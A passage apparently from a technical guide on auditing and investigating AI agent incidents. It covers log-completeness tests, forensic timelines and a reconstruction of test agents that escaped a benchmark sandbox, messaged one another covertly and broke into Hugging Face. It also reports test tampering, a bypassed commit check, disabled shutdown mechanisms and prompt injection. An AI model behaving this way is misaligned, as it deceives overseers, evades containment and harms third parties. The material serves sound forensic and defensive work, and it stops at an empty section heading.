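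The model provider sets its own schedule for deleting its copy. It may delete the copy before the operator deletes the log, or never store one if the operator has chosen zero data retention. It may also keep the copy longer than the operator keeps the log, so a customer's address could remain there after the operator has erased it. Retention periods vary between products and contracts, so the operator should get the period for its account in writing. It should also find out whether the provider will preserve data on request, because an operator that discovers an incident on the last day of that period won't have time to negotiate.

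## Testing a log before an incident

A retention policy can only preserve what the harness recorded, and operators often learn that a field is missing when an investigator asks for it. They can find out earlier by testing the log before the agent starts real work, but they first need a definition of a good enough log. Nian and colleagues, who separated auditability from accountability, derive one from the verdict an audit should produce.

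### Five requirements for an audit

A complete verdict covers the action and its context, whether the action broke a rule, who was responsible, and how well the record is protected. Each part needs different evidence, so Nian and colleagues set five requirements, each with two measures.

| Requirement | Auditor's question | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Coverage: share of relevant actions in the log | Fidelity: share of required fields kept for each logged action |
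| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the log, such as retries and approvals | Amount of activity in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the log can decide | Delay between a violation and the moment the log reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who started them | Average length of the recovered chain |
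| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection level, from 0 (none) to 3 (signed) | Time needed to verify the whole log |

The second measure often reveals problems that the first one misses. A log with nine of a run's ten phases scores 0.9 on the first measure whether the missing phase lasted one step or 1,000. If a log has no approval phase, neither lifecycle measure can show whether nobody approved the action or the harness failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that the harness could mark the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem unsolved.

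An operator sets a minimum score for each requirement, and the log must meet every minimum, so excellent signatures can't make up for missing actions. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the minimums, which they expect to depend on the risks and regulations in each setting. A reasonable starting point is to require full coverage of actions that change something and accept less for reads.

### Calculating the scores

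Let R be the set of relevant actions in a run, and C the set of those that appear in the log with at least one field. For an action *s*, let N(*s*) be the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct it and L(*s*) the fields the log contains. With vertical bars for the number of items in a set, the formulas are:

coverage = |C| / |R|

fidelity = the average, over all actions *s* in C, of |N(*s*) ∩ L(*s*)| / |N(*s*)|

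share of rules decided = (rules with a verdict of "comply" or "violate") / (all rules)

Suppose an independent trace shows that an agent took 200 relevant actions, and 180 of them are in the log. An auditor needs six fields for each action: tool, command, directory, time, exit code and files changed. Every log entry has all of these except the files changed.

- Coverage is 180 / 200 = 0.90.
- Fidelity is 5 / 6 ≈ 0.83.
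- The log holds 900 of the 1,200 fields the auditor needs, or 75%.

Despite these respectable-looking scores, the auditor can't tell whether the agent obeyed the rule "no test file may change", because no entry lists the files that changed.

Fidelity alone gives no warning of this, since it counts all fields equally. Imagine that the log contained all 200 actions and the operator had five rules:

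1. No test file may change.
2. No file outside the workspace may change.
3. No file may be deleted.
4. Nobody may call the `deploy` tool after 6 p.m.
5. Every command must start in the project folder.

Without the list of changed files, an auditor can decide only the last two rules, so the share of rules decided is 0.4. If the log lacked the exit code instead, fidelity would still be 0.83, but the auditor could decide all five.

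By convention, a run with no relevant actions scores 1 for both coverage and fidelity, because the harness had nothing to record. An operator who tests the log with such a run could get perfect scores without learning how well the harness records actions.

### When one missing field defeats a rule

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it requires a field that is missing from every entry that could help decide it. This follows because an auditor needs the relevant entries, taken together, to contain every field the rule requires. Logging more events in the same format won't supply the missing field, so a designer who leaves out one field can make a whole class of rules undecidable.

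Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through software that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software could do little more than flag risky types of action. It flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

The proposition applies only when a field is missing from every entry. If the harness listed the files changed for just one call out of 200, the proposition would no longer apply, but an auditor still couldn't rule out that the other 199 changed the tests. A tester should check that the field is recorded for every action the rule covers. In the example, even if the harness added the missing field to all 180 entries, the auditor couldn't rule out that one of the 20 unlogged actions changed the tests.

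An investigator can sometimes prove a violation with less evidence than the formal definition requires. If the log contains `rm tests/test_totals.py` and the file is missing from the agent's next listing of the folder, most people would accept that the agent deleted a test. The definition is stricter because it requires evidence that could show either that a violation occurred or that it didn't.

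All of this applies to rules that software can check mechanically. A rule such as "Do not reveal anything that could identify the customer" requires judgement about a message's content, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

### Running tasks with known effects

An operator can turn these measures into a six-step acceptance test. Doing the steps in order makes sense, because timing an investigator is of little use if the log lacks half the agent's actions.

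The first step is to run scripted tasks whose effects the tester knows in advance. A real model may choose different commands each time, so the tester can replace it with a small program that returns a prepared list of tool calls. The list should include cases that often cause trouble:

- a script such as `tidy.py` that changes one file and deletes others
- a command that fails after changing something
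- a background job that outlives its call
- several tool calls in one model reply, which made SWE-agent lose records
- a call that the policy blocks, followed by a retry that a person approves.

The tester includes the blocked call and its retry to test lifecycle coverage, because a run of simple successes would leave it untested. The tester should then repeat some tasks with the real model, since it may produce replies that are not on the prepared list.

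The second step is to compare the log with an independent trace, such as a kernel monitor's record combined with the records of any test services. The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as one action, because the coverage score depends on whether, for example, a script that deletes 214 files counts as one action or 214. The fidelity formula counts fields without checking their contents, so the tester should also compare the values. Otherwise, a log with the wrong directory for every command would get a perfect fidelity score.

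Tracers also lose events. If the trace and the log both miss an action, the calculation leaves it out and overstates coverage. To guard against this, the tester can check the trace against the list of known effects from the first step.

### Planting marked actions

In the third step, the tester plants actions that are easy to recognise and looks for them in the log. For example, a script could create a file with a random name such as `mark-7f3a` and send the name privately to the tester. The script should choose the name as it runs, because if the name were in the command, a harness that stored only the command text would appear to have recorded the effect.

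The marked actions should run through scripts, subagents, and child processes that keep running after their parent exits, because recording is most likely to fail there. The log's builders shouldn't know the marks in advance, or they might add a special rule to catch them.

If every marked action appears in the log, the tester can put an upper limit on the log's miss rate. A log that misses a share *p* of actions at random has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of recording all *n* marked actions. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 marked actions, that chance is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. So if all 300 appear, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of marked actions, so 100 actions with none missing give a limit of about 3%, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of the 300 is missing, the limit rises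 to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the marked actions are representative of the agent's real work and that misses are independent. Recording faults often break the second assumption, because a harness that fails to log one subagent's file changes may well fail to log them all. Planting the same action 300 times through the same route is therefore little better than planting it once. If the tester divides the 300 equally among scripts, child processes and subagents, each route has only 100 results and its own limit of about 3%, and the test provides no limit for routes the tester didn't try.

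Even a 1% miss rate may be too high, because an agent that takes 10,000 relevant actions a day could leave 100 of them unrecorded. A miss rate measured on ordinary work also doesn't predict how often an agent or intruder trying to avoid the log would succeed, since either would look for unrecorded routes.

### Interrupting a run and altering a copy

The fourth step is to crash the harness during a call. Jarmak describes how to test whether an agent recovers from a crash, and much of the method also works for testing logs. The tester begins by writing a claim about what should happen. For an agent that opens support tickets, the claim might be "If the harness dies after the service creates the ticket but before the harness records the result, the log will contain the entry written before the call. After a restart, the harness will mark the outcome as unknown until it checks with the service."

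The crash must happen in exactly that interval. Jarmak warns that killing a process after a fixed delay, such as two seconds, tests whatever the process was doing at that moment. Instead, the test service can send a signal when it creates the ticket, and the test software can kill the harness when it receives the signal. If the exit status shows that the harness finished normally, the trial is invalid and should not count as a pass.

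For comparison, Jarmak also recommends an identical run without a crash and a test of a deliberately poor design that should fail. For a log, the poor design could be a recorder that writes only one entry per command, after the command finishes. If this recorder passes, then probably either the crash happened outside the intended interval or the test software gave the restarted harness information it would not have in real use. The tester should also crash the harness several times in one run. Jarmak cites tests of data-processing systems in which the effect of a failure changed from one crash to the next.

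The fifth step is to alter a copy of the log and see whether the verifier detects the change. The tester should edit an entry, delete one, swap two, cut off the end, and rebuild the whole chain after a change. The tests of *Agent Flight Recorder* showed that tampering is easiest to miss in the last entry and in a rebuilt history. Whoever runs the verifier should have only what an outside auditor would have, such as the public key and the anchored hashes. They should also run it on an unaltered copy to confirm that it doesn't reject every log.

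Nian and colleagues point out that signing the old entries won't repair a log that fails this step, because someone could already have changed them.

### Timing someone from outside the team

The last step is to give the log to someone who did not build it or run the tasks, and ask fixed questions against the clock. The tester writes the questions and answers before the run. For `tidy.py`, they might be:

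- Which call changed `tests/test_totals.py`, and what did the file contain before?
- Whose request led to that call, and did it pass through a subagent?
- Did anyone approve the call, and what text did that person see?
- Did the script send any data over the network?
- What reason did the agent give before it ran the script?

At least one question should be unanswerable from the log, such as the question about the network if nothing monitored the network. The correct answer is "the log doesn't show this". A confident "no" is worse than a blank because nothing in the log supports it.

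A timed test should include the time needed to obtain keys and approvals, since an investigator would have to wait for those too. The framework's measure of delay excludes this time because it runs only from the violation until the log contains enough to reveal it, which may be hours before anyone finds the right entry.

Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish the results in a short "Auditability Card", with one question for each of the five requirements and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. A card describes only the tested configuration, so the operator should repeat the test after any change to the model, harness, tools or permissions.

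### Evidence for the framework

Nian and colleagues have not measured all five requirements on one deployed system, and they report no coverage or fidelity score for any agent's log. They rely on three separate studies of tools that members of their team built. One of these studies is about recovering information when the logs are gone.

Another study used a scanner from *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) that checks an agent's code and settings for security flaws without running the agent. In six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 findings and rated 269 critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

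Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are a proxy for auditability, but argue that a system with basic security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible when a flaw would let an attacker reach the log. However, a tool that accepts dangerous input can still record every call in full, and a secure tool may record nothing. The scan did not examine what the six projects' logs contained after a run.

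It is also unclear how many of the 617 are real flaws. The scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws in a test set that its developers assembled, and raised six false alarms. But when Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions, so the rate may not apply to the six projects. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the scanner with their own system on Langflow, a program for building agents. Their system found 11 vulnerabilities that they could trigger, and the scanner found none.

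*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) addresses the objection that good records would slow agents down. It presents a gate that checks each tool call before it runs. The gate extracts the text from the call's arguments, searches it for 22 patterns of dangerous content and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds the decision to a signed hash chain. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. These delays are negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond, although a call that needs approval can wait up to five minutes for a person.

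Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that its developers chose. It also wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, and those 6 were all database queries containing "OR". The evaluation shows that checking and recording calls can be fast, but not how complete the records are, because Yuan and colleagues did not compare them with an independent trace. Aegis also misses calls made outside the software it instruments, a gap that marked actions should expose.

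Shah and Kathrotia give more direct evidence that a log's fields determine what an auditor can find. They ran 240 scripted tasks and planted a fault in half of them. In one kind of fault, a summary of the conversation dropped a restriction that the user set. In another, the agent reused an old approval after the harness restored an earlier state. The researchers then tried to detect each fault and identify the step that caused it, using different logs of the same runs.

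| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Records of everything the harness moved into or out of the model's context, memory and environment | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that link each piece of content to its source, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The 98.3% is probably a best case, since they designed the records around the same kinds of failure they planted. The low score for the log of tool calls is more useful to an operator, because many agents keep only that kind of log.

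## Reconstructing actions and intent after an incident

Reconstruction after an incident cannot add a field that nobody captured, as Nian and colleagues point out in *Auditable Agents*. The investigator should save the evidence first, then build a timeline of actions, establish what those actions changed, and only then ask why the agent took them. Someone who starts by assuming a motive, such as "the agent was trying to cheat", will tend to look for entries that fit it, and other evidence may expire in the meantime.

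### Saving the evidence that disappears first

Digital investigators usually collect the shortest-lived evidence first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this rule to AI systems. The table condenses the paper's list of evidence, shortest-lived first.

| Evidence | What limits its recovery |
|---|---|
| The full prompt the model received | It usually disappears with the request unless someone logged it |
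| Network traffic and tool requests in transit | Only a capture that was already running will have them |
| The memory of the agent's machine | A restart clears it |
| Harness and provider logs | Retention periods end |
| Documents the agent can search, and its own saved notes | People and agents keep changing them |
| Model weights and training data | They last, but usually only the provider has them |

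Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested this order on real investigations, and it has sensible exceptions. For example, a log that expires tonight should come before the memory of an idle machine.

Ordinary repairs can destroy evidence. OpenClaw, the open-source AI assistant, deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old at startup, so an engineer who restarts a misbehaving agent could erase the log of what it did two days earlier. If the agent is still causing harm, disconnecting the machine from the network will stop most remote effects without clearing its memory. Investigators should copy the agent's transcript and notes before anyone asks it to explain itself, because the conversation may change both. The agent's explanation would also be new text, not a record of why it acted.

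The provider's copy may expire too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Those terms may have changed. On the first day, before knowing whether the data will matter, the investigator should ask the provider to preserve it, giving the account, session identifiers and times. The investigator should also ask which version of the model answered, because a provider can update a model without announcement. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that outsiders usually can't verify that the model they are testing is the one that caused the harm.

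The investigator should hash each copy on receipt, record who has handled it, and work on a duplicate.

### Listing the sources and aligning their clocks

The next step is to list every source, who controls it, the period it covers and its known gaps. The list should include sources held outside the operator's company, since the victim may have the better record. Hugging Face, for example, had the better record of the intrusion into its systems.

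The conclusions an investigator can draw depend on the evidence they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the prompts, tool calls and retrieved documents. It finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which weakens the case that the document was the cause. The provider can examine the training data and finds poisoned examples, which supports the explanation that the fault was in the model. A regulator has only the agent's outputs, and the model has since changed, so the regulator can't tell whether the fault was in the model or its inputs.

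Before combining records, the investigator has to correct for differences between clocks. An event that appears in two records can be used to estimate the difference. Suppose the agent's machine sends a payment request at 14:05:38.1 and gets the reply at 14:05:38.5, while the payment service logs the request at 14:05:41.3. The service must have received the request between those two local times, so its clock is between 2.8 and 3.2 seconds ahead. Clocks also drift, so the calculation is worth repeating at several points. The investigator should keep each original timestamp beside the corrected one in the timeline, and should not assign an order to two events that are closer together than the uncertainty.

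### How the OpenClaw study organises an investigation

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) worked out what evidence OpenClaw leaves on a disk. They installed it on a virtual machine, performed actions such as sending messages and adding calendar events, and saved a copy of the disk after each one. They compared consecutive copies to find which files each action changed, and read OpenClaw's source code to interpret those files.

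| Phase | Main question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Which model, settings and permissions did the agent have? | `openclaw.json` and its backups |
| Knowledge | What information did it have at the time? | Notes in `workspace/`, search index in `memory/` |
| Interaction | Who asked for what, and what could they see? | Session transcripts, received files |
| Actions | What did the agent do? | Session transcripts, scheduled-job records, runtime logs |
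| Attribution | Where did each action originate? | All of the above |

Two identifiers connect the records. A `runId` identifies the agent's work on one request, and a `toolCallId` identifies one tool call. The transcript stores a call and its result as separate entries linked by the call identifier, and the runtime log contains both identifiers. With invented values, the joined records might look like this:

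```
RUNTIME LOG                        TRANSCRIPT
run r3, call c7: start, end        c7: python3 tidy.py, exit 0
run r3, call c8: start, end        (no entry)
run r3, call c9: start, end        c9: pytest, exit 0
```

Call c8 ran, but the transcript has no record of it. Gruber and Hilgert treat such a mismatch as a possible sign of tampering, but software can also lose records by accident, as SWE-agent did in the tests by Dai and colleagues. Each transcript entry gives the identifier of its parent entry, so a careless deletion could leave an entry whose parent is missing. The provider's copy of the conversation would be better evidence. A call that appears in the transcript but not in the runtime log usually means little, because OpenClaw may have deleted the log on schedule.

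When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the index, so an investigator may still be able to read it. But parts of a transcript are easy to misread. In a subagent's transcript, messages labelled `user` can come from the main agent, so an investigator might blame a person for an instruction that no person gave. A transcript can also contain text that the user never saw, so a warning in it does not prove that the agent warned anyone.

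Gruber and Hilgert released `artifact-examiner`, a program that merges these records into one timeline and flags mismatches. They tested one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and examined only files on disk, not memory or network traffic. OpenClaw changes quickly, so an investigator should check that the file locations still apply.

### Recovering what an opaque call did

If the timeline contains `python3 tidy.py` but the log doesn't list the command's effects, the investigator first needs the script as it stood when the command ran. The copy on disk may be a later version, so the investigator should replay the agent's file edits from the transcript up to that command, as Baumann and colleagues do. Gruber and Hilgert suggest the same method for an agent's notes. Replaying the edits misses changes made outside the agent's tools. If the log has a hash of the script from when it ran,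 a match confirms that the reconstructed version is correct. Otherwise, a backup or a record of writes to the file can show whether anything else changed it before the command ran.

The process tree then shows which programs the script started. If the operator ran a monitor such as AgentSight, its matches provide a first link between those programs and the model's output. Without a monitor, the investigator may find only traces, such as a new scheduled job or a program that is still running.

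File snapshots show what changed. The most useful pair is the last snapshot before the call and the first one after it. If they are an hour apart, the investigator has to rule out every other program and person that could have changed the file in that hour.

To trace an agent's effect on a remote service, the investigator needs that service's log. A request identifier is the best way to match the log's entries to the agent's calls, followed by the account, the time and the content of the request. Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. That would show what the agent's request changed, which a log of successful requests may not.

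Finally, the investigator can run the script again in a sandbox. This works well for a script that only handles local files, provided the sandbox starts from the right state. If someone runs `tidy.py` on today's copy of the project, the test already contains 120, so the script doesn't change it, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that it never did. The replay has to start from the snapshot in which the test still contains 118. A replay can also mislead if the script depends on the date, or on a package or website that has changed since the original run.

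Missing values are another problem, because whoever replays a run has to fill them in. *TraceCompiler* (2026) gives an example from 168 recorded runs in a simulator whose logs hide login tokens. The researchers filled in each hidden token, preferring one from the same application's login, and then used the completed records to test rules for tracing where each token came from. This way of filling the gaps guaranteed that any rule that ignored the application would score worse, so they withdrew their claim that the difference showed something about the original runs.

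Rerunning an agent differs from rerunning its script because the agent may respond to the same request with different actions. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder could make OpenClaw either create a scheduled job or edit a file of periodic tasks. A new run can therefore show what the agent might do, but it can't establish what the agent did during the incident.

### Arguing for an intent

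Once the actions and effects are clear, the investigator can ask why the agent acted, since the reason affects the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a model that deletes its monitoring code. If the model was confused, a filter that holds destructive commands for approval might be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it would probably look for a way around the filter.

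An accusation of "scheming" needs a definition of the word. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming for using it in several ways. Some researchers apply it to a model that does harm when told to, and others only to a model that does harm unprompted. The Alignment Forum post offers a usable distinction, in which a bad action is a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and did so anyway.

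The evidence of intent varies in strength. A reasonable ranking, from strongest to weakest, is:

1. Earlier and later actions. They show what the agent had read, what else it tried, and whether it reported or hid the result.
2. Effects. They are hard to fake, but an accident and a deliberate act can have the same effect.
3. The user's instruction. It helps establish what the user allowed, but not what the agent was aiming at.
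4. The agent's full reasoning. It can reveal considerations that appear nowhere else, but it may leave out the real one.
5. The declared reason, or a provider's summary of the reasoning. Both are short and leave out more.

The content of an agent's statement can change this order. "I will hardcode the expected values" is stronger evidence of intent than "I will fix the function", because honest and dishonest agents would both offer an innocent explanation.

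The investigator should then write down rival explanations and look for facts that separate them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend including the possibility that the system worked normally and still caused harm. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection, in which hidden text redirects the agent, from "harmful misoperation", in which there is no attacker and the agent misjudges an unclear goal. Innocent explanations deserve serious attention, since the Alignment Forum post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign cause. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

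The same post describes an investigation of the model Kimi K2 Thinking. Its task was to add an automatic check to a code library and commit the change, but existing errors in the library blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi found a way around the check without fixing all the errors. The researchers tested two explanations:

- If Kimi was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate fell smoothly as they removed errors.
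- If Kimi believed that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes say so when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did.

To check whether Kimi tried to hide the workaround, they then let it choose how widely a reviewer would look. Kimi did not choose a narrow review more often after cheating. They concluded that Kimi was avoiding the work, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also warned that Kimi might have recognised the test or misunderstood it.

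Rerun experiments need the message history and a snapshot of the files, and live services may make an exact repeat impossible. Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. *Why did my model do that* reports an experiment in which moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the rate of whistleblowing only after the researchers had removed several stronger motives. Even when reruns go well, they measure how an agent tends to act, which is weaker evidence about a single past decision.

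### A verdict on `tidy.py`

For `tidy.py`, four explanations are worth testing.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Correct repair | A price list or specification, read before the change, that gives 120 |
| Honest error | A document the agent misread, or a message telling the user about the new total |
| Injected instruction | Text in something the agent read that told it to change the test |
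| Deliberate shortcut | Signs that the agent knew 118 was right, and a report that leaves out the change |

The full record lists two sources that the agent read before the call: the test file and the output of a failed test run. Suppose the output shows that the program returned 120 where the test expected 118. Suppose also that neither source contains a hidden instruction, and that the agent told the user only that the tests passed.

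The agent's only source for 120 was the program it was supposed to be checking, so it had no good evidence for the new total, though the total could still be right. If the list of sources is complete, an injected instruction is unlikely, which leaves an error or a shortcut. The agent didn't mention the change, which is consistent with a shortcut, but agents often leave details out of short messages. It may have deleted the cache because it suspected stale results, or because it was trying anything that might make the tests pass. Nothing in the record shows that it knew 118 was right.

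The correct verdict on the motive is "undetermined". An earlier call that opened a price list showing 118 would suggest that the agent took a shortcut. The investigator could also rerun the task from the snapshot, adding a sentence to the instruction that says the tests are correct. If the agent then stopped changing the test, the vague instruction would look like part of the cause.

Gruber and Hilgert allow for a similar answer. They classify an action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. Changing the test probably belongs in the second class, since the user asked for passing tests but did not say how to get them. This classification describes how much freedom the agent took but does not establish its motive.

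EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the email's hidden commands as untrusted, or had recognised them and complied anyway. They say investigators would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to diagnose the failure more precisely.

A report should give a separate confidence level for each claim. Here, the investigator could say with high confidence that the script changed the test, with moderate confidence that nobody told the user, and that the motive is undetermined. The user can check the price and forbid changes to tests without waiting for more certainty.

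### Using models as investigators

A language model can read a transcript of hundreds of calls in minutes. It is useful for finding where a file first appears, summarising long outputs and suggesting explanations that a person has missed, but it is much less reliable at deciding what went wrong.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on failed multi-agent runs. Given complete transcripts, automated methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 35% to 54% of cases, but the decisive step in only 12.5% to 25.5%, so investigators who relied on them to find that step would usually examine the wrong one. The method that was best at identifying the agent was worst at identifying the step.

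Models can make other errors when they investigate an incident. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports from preliminary experiments that general-purpose models did not use knowledge of common agent failures when they explained a trace. Models can also accept a plausible excuse, as the Claude monitor did with "backward compatibility". An investigating model also reads whatever the attacker wrote. Li, Li and Li warn that attacker-controlled content can distort logs, and a hidden instruction that misled the original agent might also mislead the investigating model.

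The instructions given to a model investigating an incident can also bias its findings. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches for real incidents of AI scheming, tells its classifier to assume an ordinary error when it is uncertain. This sensibly avoids inflating the count of incidents. In a single investigation, however, the model should be able to answer "undetermined", because defaulting to either guilt or innocence would hide the uncertainty.

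Several checks help:

- Require an entry number and an exact quotation for every claim, and use ordinary software to confirm that the quotation is in that entry.
- Have a person read the cited entries and those around them, since a real quotation can still mislead out of context.
- Ask a second model to argue for a rival explanation from the same entries, without showing it the first model's answer.
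- Include a few past cases with known answers, to see how often the model gets them wrong.
- Give the model no tools that could change the evidence or send it elsewhere.

A program such as `artifact-examiner` can merge logs and match identifiers without a language model. It does this the same way each time, and another investigator can repeat the work.

### When only the agents' text survives

Sometimes the logs are gone and the investigator has only a document that several agents wrote. Nian, Cao and colleagues propose implicit execution tracing for this case. Each agent has a secret key, which slightly shifts the probability of each word it might write next. These shifts leave a pattern that readers can't see but an auditor with the keys can test for.

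The auditor gives each token a score under each agent's key, then averages the scores over a short stretch of text:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x<sub>t</sub>(a) + x<sub>t+1</sub>(a) + … + x<sub>t+w−1</sub>(a)]

Here *t* is the position in the text, *a* is the agent, *w* is the number of tokens in the stretch, and *x* is the score of one token. The agent with the highest average score probably wrote that stretch. Where the highest-scoring agent changes, one agent's part probably ends and another's begins.

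In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The best method without a planted signal correctly assigned 72.9% to 76.6%, so the keys added 5 to 12 percentage points in matched settings.

In a second test, the researchers tried to identify which agent was to blame in the failed runs described above. When they removed the agents' names from the transcripts, the ordinary methods were right in at most 4.2% of cases. With the planted signals, accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were present. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 81.8% to 86.7%, because they come from different data and a harder question. An auditor may know who wrote most of a conversation and still blame the wrong agent. Accuracy below 25% is too low to support an accusation without other evidence.

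The operator must plant the signals before the incident, and the agents must cooperate. Heavy rewriting weakens the signals, and the researchers did not test the method against someone trying to remove or forge them.

The method also suits reports better than tool calls. *TRACE* (2026) points out that agent logs store structured actions and mostly lose the original token sequence, which would carry the signal. Agents also often have only one sensible tool to choose, so shifting the probabilities at that point can spoil the task. A command as short as `python3 tidy.py` would contain almost no signal.

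Even when implicit execution tracing works, it recovers only authorship. If four agents wrote a sales report, tracing might show that the second wrote the paragraph with the wrong total. It could not show where that agent got the total or whether the agent knew it was wrong.

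## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, reconstructed from both sides

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from the traces the agents left outside OpenAI. OpenAI and two research organisations later reconstructed it from the agents' transcripts.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but let them install software through Artifactory, a package store on its network. The agents found ways to use Artifactory to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. On July 10 they found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. From July 11 to 13 they ran their own code on Hugging Face's production servers, took more credentials, and copied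 private data and source code.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an autonomous agent system and more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not yet know which model the system used. It published a fuller technical timeline on July 27, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary. By then Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13.

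The reconstruction had four parts:

1. **Agent logs.** The agents had taken over a code-testing sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and they used it as a base for the attack. While Hugging Face was stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox.
2. **Commands.** It mapped the logged actions to shell commands and to submissions that the agents had made to the sandbox's evaluation program.
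3. **Platform logs.** It matched those actions with its own records, including logs from its API and from the machines that process datasets.
4. **Hidden content.** The agents had split some of their code and data into chunks and encrypted it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, helped Hugging Face decipher most of this material.

The third part matters because the agents had full control of the sandbox and could have altered the logs there.

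Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, so the stolen credentials in the logs stayed there. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, and advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

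A person who read one action a minute without a break would take about twelve days to get through all 17,600, or 37 working days of eight hours. Reading one cluster a minute would still take more than four days. The agents averaged almost three recovered actions a minute over the whole period, and their pace varied a great deal. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

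| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up a base |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Moving from the first servers into the wider network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

Hugging Face said most of these actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). An investigator therefore had to find the relatively few that worked, but the failures were useful evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

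More than a quarter of the recovered actions date from July 9 and 10, before the agents had extracted anything from Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's logs probably contained few of these actions. Without the logs from the sandbox, its account would have started much later and included little about how the agents prepared.

### What Hugging Face could not recover

Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions, but the total is unknown. The company retrieved only some of the logs on the sandbox, and some of the encrypted material remained unread. It also had no record of events inside OpenAI's network, so its timeline relies on OpenAI's public statement for the escape from the test environment.

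The number of agents was also unclear from outside. The July 16 disclosure mentions a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but the timeline's summary describes the attacker as a single agent. If many agents send commands through one shared machine, the victim has little evidence to tell them apart.

The largest gap was the agents' reasoning, so Hugging Face could only infer a motive. It concluded that the agent wanted to cheat by stealing the benchmark's solutions. It had good grounds for this, because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark.

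Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that the agent made every destructive request to a cloud service with the option `DryRun=True`, which tells the service to simulate the action. He took this as a sign that the agent was mapping what it could do and did not want to break anything. That is plausible, but a careless intruder could also use simulated requests to learn whether the real ones would be allowed.

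### How the two companies matched their evidence

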